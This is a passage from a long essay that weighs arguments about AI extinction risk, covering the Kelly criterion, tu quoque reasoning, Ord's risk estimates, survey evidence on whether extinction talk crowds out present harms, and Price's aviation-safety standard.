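### The Kelly criterion

Alexander's main argument comes from gambling. He imagines a player with $1,000 who can bet once a day on a coin flip at even odds and guesses correctly 75% of the time. Betting everything each day gives the highest average winnings, but she has a 76% chance of having nothing left after five days. He concludes that science and technology are very good bets that people should take repeatedly, but that nobody should stake everything on a single bet, however good it is.

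The rule behind this, the Kelly criterion, gives the share of her money that a player should stake each time if she wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If she wins with probability p, and each dollar she stakes wins b dollars, she should stake

f = p − (1 − p)/b

At even odds b is 1, so the share is 2p − 1. In the example from Putanumonit's blog post *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020), she has a 55% chance of winning and should stake 10%. In Alexander's game she should stake half, and with a 90% chance of winning, 80%.

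The table shows what happens at a 90% chance of winning if she starts with $1 and bets 50 times.

| Stake each time | Average result | Typical result (45 wins, 5 losses) | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about $55 billion | about $98 million | 0% |
| Everything | about $5.8 trillion | $0 | 99.5% |

The player who stakes everything has an average about a hundred times higher, but only because she has a 0.5% chance of winning all 50 bets and leaving with about $1,100 trillion.

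Alexander applies this to civilisation. People have lost some bets on technology, including leaded petrol and thalidomide, and have mostly recovered. In his example, if people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a handful die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If they try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance that everyone dies is 1,023 in 1,024.

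That figure assumes even odds and depends on the number of attempts. If each technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, ten of them would together carry a 65% risk. The gambler is ruined because she stakes everything repeatedly, and on a single bet at those odds she would keep her money nine times in ten. The argument is therefore strong against a policy of accepting such risks whenever they come up, as is Häggström's warning about successive AI releases, but it is much weaker against a risk that humanity would take only once.

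The Kelly criterion doesn't give a risk threshold either. It comes from maximising the average logarithm of the player's money, and the blog post *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* notes that there is nothing special about the logarithm. A player who valued every dollar equally would do best on average by staking everything. The logarithm makes losing everything infinitely bad, so the rule would forbid any chance of ruin, however small. Alexander doesn't go that far, since he accepts that the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a germ that killed everybody, and he doesn't want to rule out ever building AI. He therefore needs something other than Kelly's formula to say how small the chance must be.

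The gambler also has choices that humanity may lack. She can bet 80% of her money, but nobody can launch a superintelligence that puts only 80% of humanity at risk. Supporters of AI can answer that research consists of many small bets, and that a Kelly gambler who keeps winning should make larger ones. This is a good reply as long as each step risks only part of what people have. The gambler can also leave the casino with her money, whereas people who decline to build AI still face other dangers, and a rival may build it anyway.

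### Many deaths and the death of everyone

At today's death rate, ordinary causes will kill as many people in about 130 years as are alive now, but humanity will continue because others will be born. A catastrophe that killed everyone this year would cause the same number of deaths and end humanity.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might then last far longer than the few thousand years it has existed.

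With today's 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million alive. If only the number of deaths matters, going from peace to that war is 99 times as bad as going from that war to extinction. Agreeing with Parfit requires counting something else, such as the lives that will never begin or the end of everything people have built over generations. Someone who thinks that only people already alive matter can consistently reject his ranking, but she should then count a 10% chance of extinction only as an expected loss of 800 million lives.

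*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) identifies another difference, which depends on parents caring about their children. A mother who may die young can still save for her daughter, but there is less point in saving for anyone if everyone may die together. The paper argues that people who come to believe in a high risk of extinction should therefore become more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it, unless they expect a measure to work and can lower their estimate of the risk. If this is right, someone who is alarmed about extinction but does little about it may doubt that anything would help.

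Economists such as Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who have asked which attitudes to risk natural selection would favour, have found a related difference between independent and shared risks. According to *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021), a population grows at the arithmetic mean of the possible outcomes when each individual's luck is separate, but at the geometric mean, which is lower, when everyone has the same luck.

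Suppose that each of 1,000 animals has a 90% chance of leaving two surviving offspring and a 10% chance of leaving none. If their luck is independent, the population will grow by about 80% a generation. If their luck is shared, the whole population has a 90% chance of doubling each generation and a 10% chance of dying out. Its chance of surviving 50 generations is about 0.5%, the same as the chance that the gambler who stakes everything still has money after 50 bets. Each animal faces the same odds in both cases, so you can't tell from an individual's risk how much danger the species is in.

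Shared risk slows growth even if it could never kill everyone. If good and bad generations are equally likely, and a population doubles in the good ones and halves in the bad ones, it doesn't grow in the long run. If each animal faced the same odds independently, the population would grow by 25% a generation.

Robson concluded in 1996 that natural selection should make individuals more cautious about shared risks than about independent ones. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) reports that the difference can disappear in models where births and deaths happen continuously and don't depend on age. So the evolutionary explanation is less secure than the simple example suggests, though an event that killed every animal at once would end the species in any model.

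Even if the result were secure, it would explain only why people might dread shared risks, not whether they ought to, because some traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants are ones few people would defend. The example does help explain why regulators might treat road deaths and a possible extinction differently, even if each person's yearly risk of dying were the same. People who survive a year of road deaths can make the roads safer, but no one would be left to learn from an extinction.

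### What people lose by waiting

A delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it. In the project example, waiting reduced the owner's gain by a tenth. If the gain were a cure, most patients might lose little by waiting a year, but those who died in that year would lose all of it. Bostrom's timing model includes these deaths, so its recommended waits are shorter for the old and the sick. The figure of 81 is therefore an average over people with very different prospects.

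A delay may also never end. Governments might leave a ban in place long after the reasons for it had gone, or researchers might move to other fields and take their skills with them. Nuclear power shows that this danger is real. According to Aaronson, endless bureaucracy kept raising the cost of reactors, even though people still knew how to build them. Countries could build more reactors now, but the deaths from coal smoke in the meantime cannot be reversed.

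A chance that the project never resumes lowers the value of waiting in proportion. Suppose the risk of a permanent loss of 1,000 is 5% instead of 10%. Going ahead now is then worth 45 and waiting to find out is worth 85.5, so waiting is still better unless the chance that the project never resumes is above about 47%. If the risk is 2%, going ahead is worth 78 and waiting 88.2, so a 12% chance of never resuming makes waiting the worse choice.

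People who agree about the danger of AI may therefore disagree about pausing its development because they disagree about whether governments would ever lift the pause. A fixed end date would make a pause less likely to become permanent. But if the research took longer than planned, companies might resume development on that date knowing no more than they did at the start.

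## When pointing to an opponent's inconsistency is a fair argument

If a woman who argues against a pause in AI development has campaigned for years to close nuclear plants, her opponents will want to mention it. Logicians call this reply a tu quoque, Latin for "you too". It answers a claim by pointing out that the speaker does not live by it or apply it elsewhere.

Textbooks usually class the tu quoque as a fallacy. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, discusses a typical example, in which a father who smokes tells his son not to because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The son replies that his father smokes too and has no right to lecture him. The father's habit doesn't make cigarettes any safer, so his warning is still true. Similarly, the woman's campaign against nuclear plants can't show that AI is dangerous. An article in Scientific American therefore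 advises readers to set aside their instinctive response to accusations of hypocrisy and focus on the real issue.

But the son said that his father had no right to lecture him, not that smoking was healthy. A charge of inconsistency can target a claim, the speaker's sincerity in making it, or the speaker's standing to blame others. It rarely refutes the claim, but it can be a good objection to the speaker's sincerity or standing.

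### Doubting the speaker's word

Sincerity matters when people rely on what a speaker tells them. Suppose an executive assures regulators that his company's AI doctor is safe, but won't let it treat his own children. The regulators have good reason to stop taking his word for it. If he gives them trial results, they can judge those for themselves, although Aikin points out that an insincere speaker may have picked only the favourable evidence.

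Aikin sets several conditions on this use of the argument. The speaker's conduct has to be a habit, so a vegetarian who once gave in and ate ribs may still sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong. It also has to be recent and freely chosen, so an atheist isn't a hypocrite for having been an altar boy 30 years ago. And the two situations must be alike. A child who complains that his father stays up later hasn't found a double standard, because children need more sleep.

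Inconsistency can also suggest that a speaker's stated principle isn't her real reason. *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (Anderson, Aikin and colleagues, 2011) discusses American commentators who opposed gay marriage in order to preserve traditional marriage, but had divorced several times. Strict traditional rules would have kept them with their first wives, so something else was probably behind their opposition. In the same way, if a man says he opposes AI because nobody consented to the risk, but he has never minded any other risk imposed without consent, he probably has another reason. The consent objection may still be right, and someone who applies it consistently can make it.

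Sometimes the inconsistency is only hypothetical, as when a critic tells an AI engineer, "You'd think this was dangerous if you didn't work there." Anderson and colleagues think such a remark is relevant if the imagined change would improve the person's judgement. Football fans see more fouls by the other team, so it is fair to ask what a fan would say about his own team's fouls if he supported neither side. It is not fair to tell an opponent of the death penalty that she would change her mind if someone murdered her child, because grief would distort her sense of proportionate punishment.

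In a commentary on Anderson and colleagues, the philosopher Christoph Lumer doubts that any one position is the right one for making a moral judgement. He argues that a good judgement must take account of everyone's situation, so the question should only invite people to think again. The engineer can also deny that she would change her mind, and she probably knows better than her critic whether she would.

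### When nobody could follow the advice

A speaker's failure to follow her own advice may show that the advice is too demanding. If someone with plenty of money and every motive to follow a rule still can't do so, perhaps nobody can, and people have no duty to do what they can't do.

Aikin shows that a speaker can sometimes turn this argument around, a move he calls "tu quoque judo". Critics called the former US vice-president Al Gore a hypocrite for flying around the world to warn about global warming. Aikin compares him to a passenger during a train robbery who says that everyone should rush the robber. Together the passengers could overpower the robber, but anyone who tried alone would be shot, so the passenger is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat. If even Gore can't do his work without flying, that supports his complaint that governments and industry have done too little. The father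 who smokes can likewise say that his failure to quit shows how addictive cigarettes are.

An AI engineer who wants every company to stop can give the same reply when critics ask why she hasn't resigned. If her resignation alone would achieve nothing, staying in her job is consistent with her proposal, and may even illustrate the competition she wants governments to restrain. The reply would not work if she had told every engineer to resign today regardless of what the others did.

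### The right to complain

Whether someone has the standing to blame others is a moral question, separate from whether they believe what they say. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks its next system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and he scolds a laboratory for research with a one in a million chance of starting a pandemic. He may sincerely think the laboratory is reckless. The virologists can still reply that he is in no position to blame them, but that doesn't make their work safer or answer the objections of people who live near the laboratory.

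The loss of standing also has limits. Anderson and colleagues imagine a general on trial for firebombing civilians who says that the enemy would have done the same. They reject this defence, partly because the enemy's civilians would not deserve to die even if their army had behaved as badly. Lumer questions whether anyone who breaks a rule loses the right to have others follow it when dealing with him. If his doubt is justified, even a reckless AI executive still has the right to ask a virologist not to infect him.

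### Which verdict to change

Suppose a man wants strict limits on nuclear reactors and none on AI, admits that he can find no relevant difference between the two, and wants to correct the inconsistency. Lumer counts five ways of resolving such a conflict between two claims. The man can give up either view and keep the other, give up either and suspend judgement on the other, or give up both, perhaps in favour of moderate limits for each hazard. Lumer concludes that a tu quoque is a legitimate request to make one's views coherent, but not an argument for any particular way of doing so.

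John Broome (2005) argues in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that rationality requires certain combinations of attitudes. It requires that, if you intend to reach a goal and believe that some step is necessary, you intend that step. You can satisfy this requirement by intending the step or by giving up the goal. *The Normativity of Rationality* shows why giving up the goal must be an option. If you want a job and believe that you could get it only by killing your main rival, you should give up on the job rather than plan a murder.

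Suppose instead that each of the man's views required him to change the other to match. Being strict about reactors would then require him to be strict about AI, and being lax about AI would require him to be lax about reactors. If he obeyed both rules, he would be lax about reactors and strict about AI, which is as inconsistent as before. A requirement on the combination avoids this absurdity because it rules out only holding both views while believing the cases are alike.

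It also doesn't follow that he has a reason to tighten the limits on AI. Broome imagines someone who wants to avoid being hungry this afternoon and could do so either by eating the lunch in front of her or by killing herself. She has a reason to do one or the other, but no reason to kill herself. Likewise, the man's inconsistency gives him at most a reason to either tighten the limits on AI or loosen those on reactors, and he can only tell which from evidence about reactors and AI.

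According to *The Normativity of Rationality*, Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder object that some ways of escaping an incoherent state can be better than others. If a woman believes that she ought to vote for an AI safety bill but doesn't intend to, it seems rational for her to form the intention, and not to decide that the bill must be bad. The objection is strong when someone fails to act on her own judgement, but the man's problem is a clash between two judgements, and neither takes priority just because he holds it.

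A lawmaker who supports strict limits on reactors but not on AI could become consistent by relaxing his view of reactors. If strict limits are right for both, he would then be wrong about two hazards instead of one. A campaigner who accuses him of inconsistency to win support for AI rules therefore risks prompting him to vote to weaken the rules on reactors.

Philosophers disagree about how much incoherence matters in itself. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), Broome found no satisfactory argument that people always have a reason to be coherent, though he was inclined to think they do. In *Rationality*, he says it would probably be too demanding to require people to have no inconsistent beliefs at all. Anyone who is not very complacent thinks that some of her beliefs are false, although she thinks each of them is true. So if a regulator has views on hundreds of hazards and two of them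 conflict, that is a reason to look again at those two hazards, but not a reason to think her irrational.

Coherence also depends only on what is in a person's mind. Broome describes a guest in a burning hotel who doesn't know about the fire. He ought to jump from the window, but he isn't irrational for staying in his room. Someone who is calm about AI because she doesn't believe it could kill anyone may be as badly mistaken as the guest, but critics who think she is wrong about the facts should not call her inconsistent.

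Arguments from a person's own commitments also apply only to people who share those commitments. If a campaigner gets a passenger to agree that nobody should ever take a 10% risk of death, he can show her that this rules out building AI, but his argument doesn't apply to a heart patient who never accepted the rule. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* reports the name "illicit metabasis" for the mistake of claiming that such an argument proves its conclusion to anyone else.

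### Isolated demands for rigor

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander named a common kind of double standard. He imagines the philosopher Heraclitus, who said that nobody can step in the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he says that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow is no longer the one they bought. Yet when he puts his money in a bank, he expects to get it back. Alexander wouldn't mind if Heraclitus gave up property altogether, or if he kept his doubts and respected ordinary ownership. He objects to Heraclitus applying the theory only to other people's property.

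Alexander accused the journalist Matt Yglesias of something similar. Yglesias had argued against humanitarian air strikes because the same money would do far more good if spent on preventing malaria. Alexander thought Yglesias's numbers were wrong, but also that Yglesias would never apply this test to government spending he liked, such as public television.

In another of Alexander's examples, an official rejects a series of studies that favour a minimum wage. He objects first that the statistical evidence is too weak, then that there was no randomised trial, then that other teams may have hidden contrary results. But he accepts a study of six restaurants in Ohio, with no statistically significant result, as proof that the minimum wage is harmful. This shows that he is biased, but his earlier objections were still reasonable. He could correct the bias by judging the Ohio study by the same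 standards, which it would fail.

The test applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A campaigner makes an isolated demand for rigor if she quotes the 10% median risk from AI Impacts' 2024 survey but cites the survey's low response rate to dismiss its finding that only 34% of researchers wanted slower progress. A sceptic does the same if he accepts the 34% finding but dismisses the risk estimate because of the response rate.

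Different standards of evidence can still be fair. Someone might want stronger evidence before launching an AI system than before delaying one, because a mistaken launch could be permanent. She is being consistent if she asks for the same of other irreversible projects, including ones she likes.

Passing the test doesn't make someone right either, since a lobbyist who opposed every safety rule for every product would pass. So would the philosopher Protagoras, who boasts at the end of Alexander's western that he alone was consistent, because he had said from the start that his self-interest determined the truth.

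### How to check before accusing

These points suggest a procedure for anyone who suspects an opponent of inconsistency:

1. State both risks in the same units, using the opponent's own estimates.
2. List how the hazards differ in benefits, alternatives, consent, reversibility and uncertainty.
3. Ask whether the opponent would accept each difference as relevant if it cut the other way.
4. Allege inconsistency only over the differences that fail this test.

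Suppose a senator named Carl supports a bill that would require an independent panel to approve any experiment that makes flu viruses spread more easily. He opposes a similar bill that would require approval before companies launch their most powerful AI systems. He thinks a laboratory doing the flu research has a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 20 million people, which means 20,000 expected deaths a year. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 1%. Spread evenly over ten years and five companies, that is a one in 5,000 chance per company each year, or 1.6 million expected deaths a year.

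By his own estimates, an AI company is 80 times as dangerous as the laboratory. If he had put the ten-year risk from AI below about one in 8,000, the laboratory would have been more dangerous, and his critics would have had to dispute his estimate rather than his consistency.

His critics then ask him about the differences.

| Difference | What Carl says about AI | What he says about the laboratory | Does he treat it the same way? |
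|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | It could cure many diseases | He would ease the rules for research likely to produce a vaccine | Yes |
| Alternatives | A foreign company would build it anyway | A reckless foreign laboratory is no excuse | No |
| Consent | People choose to use it | Volunteers in its vaccine trials can't consent for everyone else | No |
| Reversibility | A company can withdraw a faulty system | Nobody can recall a virus | Not if the system could kill everyone first |
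| Uncertainty | The risk estimates are guesswork | Disagreement among experts is a reason for strict rules | No |

Carl can defend his vote only by pointing to the benefits, but that may be a good defence. Suppose each company launches one system a year, each system would save a million lives a year, and a review would delay it by six months. The delay would cause 500,000 deaths, so the review would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least 31% of the 1.6 million expected deaths. If Carl thinks that reviewers would miss most dangerous systems, his vote is consistent with his figures. He can still support the laboratory panel even if it would prevent only a tenth of the deaths there, as long as delaying the research would cause fewer than 2,000 deaths.

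His critics can fairly say that he uses foreign competition and uncertainty as excuses for AI companies but not for virologists. He can answer by dropping those two arguments against the AI bill, or by accepting them for the flu research too and relaxing his view of it. But consistency doesn't oblige him to vote for the bill, because his argument from benefits might be enough on its own.

They also have to answer the same questions. If one of them supports the AI bill because experts disagree about the danger, but opposed the pathogen bill because experts disagreed about leaks, she has made Carl's mistake in reverse.

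## Whether people worried about AI neglect comparable risks

Carl's critics could compare two of his votes, but people who accuse AI campaigners of neglecting other dangers usually have a whole movement in mind, which makes the accusation harder to test. Some say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Others say that people who worry about AI ignore nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, or that they want caution only for AI. People who worry about AI, in turn, accuse sceptics of accepting strict rules for planes, drugs and reactors but dismissing them for AI.

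Neglect of comparable risks isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, just as the father's smoking isn't evidence that cigarettes are safe. It could mean that people worried about AI are misdirecting their effort, and there is some evidence on whether they are.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The charge that worry about existential risk from AI crowds out attention to other problems appears in a 2023 *Nature* editorial and in remarks by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and by Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

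In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) says he thinks AI executives distract people on purpose. Tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research, he writes, whereas AI executives talk up future dangers so that present ones look small. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. This is a good reason to doubt those executives' sincerity, but many academics with no AI company to protect gave similar warnings. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published by his employer, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a milder complaint. It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects human-level AI as the sole focus, and objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while today's models already need governing. It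 also finds weaknesses in how effective altruists and others who prioritize the far future approach AI's social and political effects.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

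The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The last column adjusts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some results would look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
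| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction but didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the charge of neglect, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in that study also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

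A survey experiment is a weak test of what happens to budgets and laws, however. A participant can rate both dangers at 8 out of 10 without giving anything up, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between the two. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

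### Laws and grants

The evidence about laws is a collection of examples, and the two sides sometimes use the same one. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, cite a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Critics said that such bills steered American debate towards speculative threats. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill and signed several others about present problems such as deepfakes. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.)

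The veto shows that the bill did not replace a law on present harms, but it doesn't show what Californian lawmakers would otherwise have done with the time they spent on the bill. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics because it concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international meeting naturally takes up worldwide dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats.

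They also report that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding. The Ford Foundation, for instance, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its yearly support roughly quadrupled in the months after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news. One funder's grants can't rule out losses elsewhere, and foundations often take months to decide, so a change in attitudes in 2023 might have affected only later grants.

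Warnings about extinction may also attract less attention than warnings about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Experts don't seem fixated on extinction either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power and disinformation. The short period favours present dangers, so experts might have answered differently about the whole century.

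The two kinds of work do sometimes conflict. Swoboda and colleagues note that a developer worried about bias might spend its effort cleaning training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might think useless. Other measures, such as a rule requiring companies to report serious failures, would serve both purposes.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make the clearest accusation of inconsistency in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). They think it inconsistent to halt AI because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant germs, which they say most discussions of AI's dangers leave out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan make a related point about urgency in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They doubted that extinction from AI was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic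 or the threat of nuclear war, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imminent.

Both were responding to the Statement on AI Risk, which mentions some of these dangers. The Center for AI Safety announced it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Under the statement, preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, among others. Lazar and colleagues note that the statement leaves out climate change, but its signatories plainly did not deny that other dangers matter.

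Signing a sentence requires no sacrifice, though, and the word "alongside" doesn't rank the dangers. Someone who thinks AI is a hundred times less urgent than nuclear war could sincerely sign the sentence. This may help explain its popularity. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord ranked these dangers by estimating the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his figures for AI and for all risks together. The interview summary in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) gives his figure for engineered pandemics, and EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* lists the rest.

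| Danger | Ord's estimate | Compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI that people fail to align with human values | 1 in 10 | |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | a third |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | a hundredth |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | a hundredth |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | a thousandth |
| All risks, including unforeseen ones | 1 in 6 | |

Jecker and colleagues' charge assumes that the other dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential. Ord rejects that assumption for nuclear war and climate change, so he can consistently give AI far more attention than either. His critics would have to show that his estimates are wrong, which they may well be. Ord himself warned, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, that the numbers show only the right order of magnitude. *Critical review of The Precipice* reassesses his two largest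 estimates, for AI and engineered pandemics, and argues that their accuracy matters because his thesis depends on this being a period of unusually high risk.

Anyone who relies on the one in ten estimate for AI in Ord's table should take engineered pandemics about a third as seriously as AI. A campaigner who cites the AI estimate but has never considered engineered pandemics is using the table selectively.

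Ord's comparison counts only catastrophes that end humanity or its prospects, which makes nuclear war look smaller than it would to someone counting deaths. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people (invented figures), or 200 million expected deaths. A 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, so AI would be four times as bad, not a hundred times as in Ord's comparison. Someone with no special concern for humanity's survival has much less reason than Ord to prioritise AI over nuclear war.

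Lazar and colleagues' argument from urgency depends on when the danger is expected. In 2023 they assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If signatories did think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, Lazar and colleagues wrote, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to an executive who thinks the danger is near and carries on, although he might answer that rivals would continue without him. It has less force against Hubinger, who worries mainly about later systems and can consistently leave today's running.

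How people spend money would be better evidence of neglect than what they sign. Jecker and colleagues describe the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's worry that the logic of effective altruism favours spending on computers over malaria nets. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, concedes that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, would move resources away from the global poor. But GiveWell, which Jecker and colleagues list among the movement's organisations, is best known for directing donations to malaria charities. Open Philanthropy, another on their list and a major funder of AI safety research, has also funded pandemic preparedness and global health. The movement as a whole has therefore not ignored other dangers, though some members may have.

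### What one more person can do

Unequal attention would be reasonable even if everyone agreed on the size of each danger, because the best place to work or give is where one more person or dollar would achieve the most.

Suppose 10,000 people work on a danger with a 4% chance of catastrophe, 100 people work on one with a 1% chance, and each doubling of the workforce cuts either chance by a tenth. Another 100 people would double the smaller group and cut its danger from 1% to 0.9%. In the larger group, they would cut the danger by only about 0.006 percentage points, less than a sixteenth as much. If people could move freely between the two, the best division would be about six people on the larger danger for every one on the smaller, instead of a hundred.

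This is a good defence for someone who works on AI and leaves nuclear war to others, provided AI has fewer people working on it relative to the size of the risk. In 2020 nearly every risk on Ord's list was underfunded. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports his estimate that the world spent more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks. AI has attracted far more attention since then. A campaigner who chose it in 2020 because few others had should check whether that is still true, since the same reasoning could now favour working on pathogens.

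The defence also assumes that extra people can reduce the danger. Lazar and colleagues say that we can mitigate AI's present harms without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a hundred more researchers might achieve nothing, and they would be better employed on a smaller harm with a known remedy. Safety researchers would answer that nobody finds a method without looking for one, which is true but doesn't show how soon they will find it.

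### Caution for AI and no other technology

Aaronson's comparison of AI campaigners with opponents of nuclear power suggests a different complaint, that people fear AI while accepting the risks of other technologies. Many people who fear AI are enthusiastic about reactors, vaccines and gene therapy. Scott Alexander, who defends nuclear power and wants caution about AI, is an obvious example.

A rule that singles out technologies able to kill everyone before anybody can correct the mistake would cover advanced AI and some engineered viruses, but not reactors or vaccines. Swoboda and colleagues draw a similar line, saying that humanity probably gets only one chance with superintelligent AI. Ord is consistent with this rule because he puts an engineered pandemic second on his list of risks, and so is Alexander, who would object to a supervirus laboratory. People who follow such a rule are strict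 about only a few technologies because only a few could do that much harm.

The complaint is much stronger when the feared harm is ordinary. Suppose a woman wants a company to prove that its medical chatbot never gives a dangerous dose before anyone may use it. She also thinks drug regulators should approve new medicines sooner, because patients die while they wait. A bad dose from a chatbot and a bad reaction to a drug both harm one patient at a time, and doctors can detect and correct both. Patients may also suffer while they wait for the chatbot. She can't justify her different standards by the risk of extinction, so she needs another reason, such as better monitoring of drugs after approval.

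### Strict rules for planes

The philosopher Huw Price makes the charge in the other direction. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Everyone accepts this for aircraft, he thinks, and Nature's editors forgot it when they dismissed warnings about extinction as fearmongering. (Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.)

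Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned against launching in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000, while engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100 launches. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price uses a much stricter figure from commercial aviation. He treats its rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on the risk to accept.

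By that standard, being fairly sure that the pessimists are wrong isn't enough. Suppose a sceptic is 99% certain they are wrong, but thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if they are right. Her overall estimate is then 0.1%, which is 10,000 times Price's limit. To get below the limit, she would have to put the chance that the pessimists are right at less than one in a million, although some of them are leading scientists in the field.

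Sceptics can object that Price's low bar would also have us take a doomsday preacher seriously, because no one is 99.9999% sure that the preacher is wrong either. Price answers that we should listen to people with relevant expertise, which excludes the preacher but leaves experts on both sides of the AI dispute. He also means the bar as a test for taking a danger seriously, which sometimes requires little sacrifice. For example, physicists who worried about killer strangelets studied the question, and the collider still opened.

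The charge of inconsistency doesn't fit most of the people Price criticises. Nature's editors wanted action on what they called actual risks, and Lazar and colleagues explicitly support applying the precautionary principle to AI. Both disagree with Price about which dangers are real enough to regulate. The charge would better fit an investor who is glad that regulators test drugs and aircraft before sale but wants no government tests of any AI system. Regulators inspect a new type of aircraft without waiting for it to crash, which weakens the reply that drugs and planes have killed people and advanced AI hasn't.

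### Ordinary cost-benefit rules

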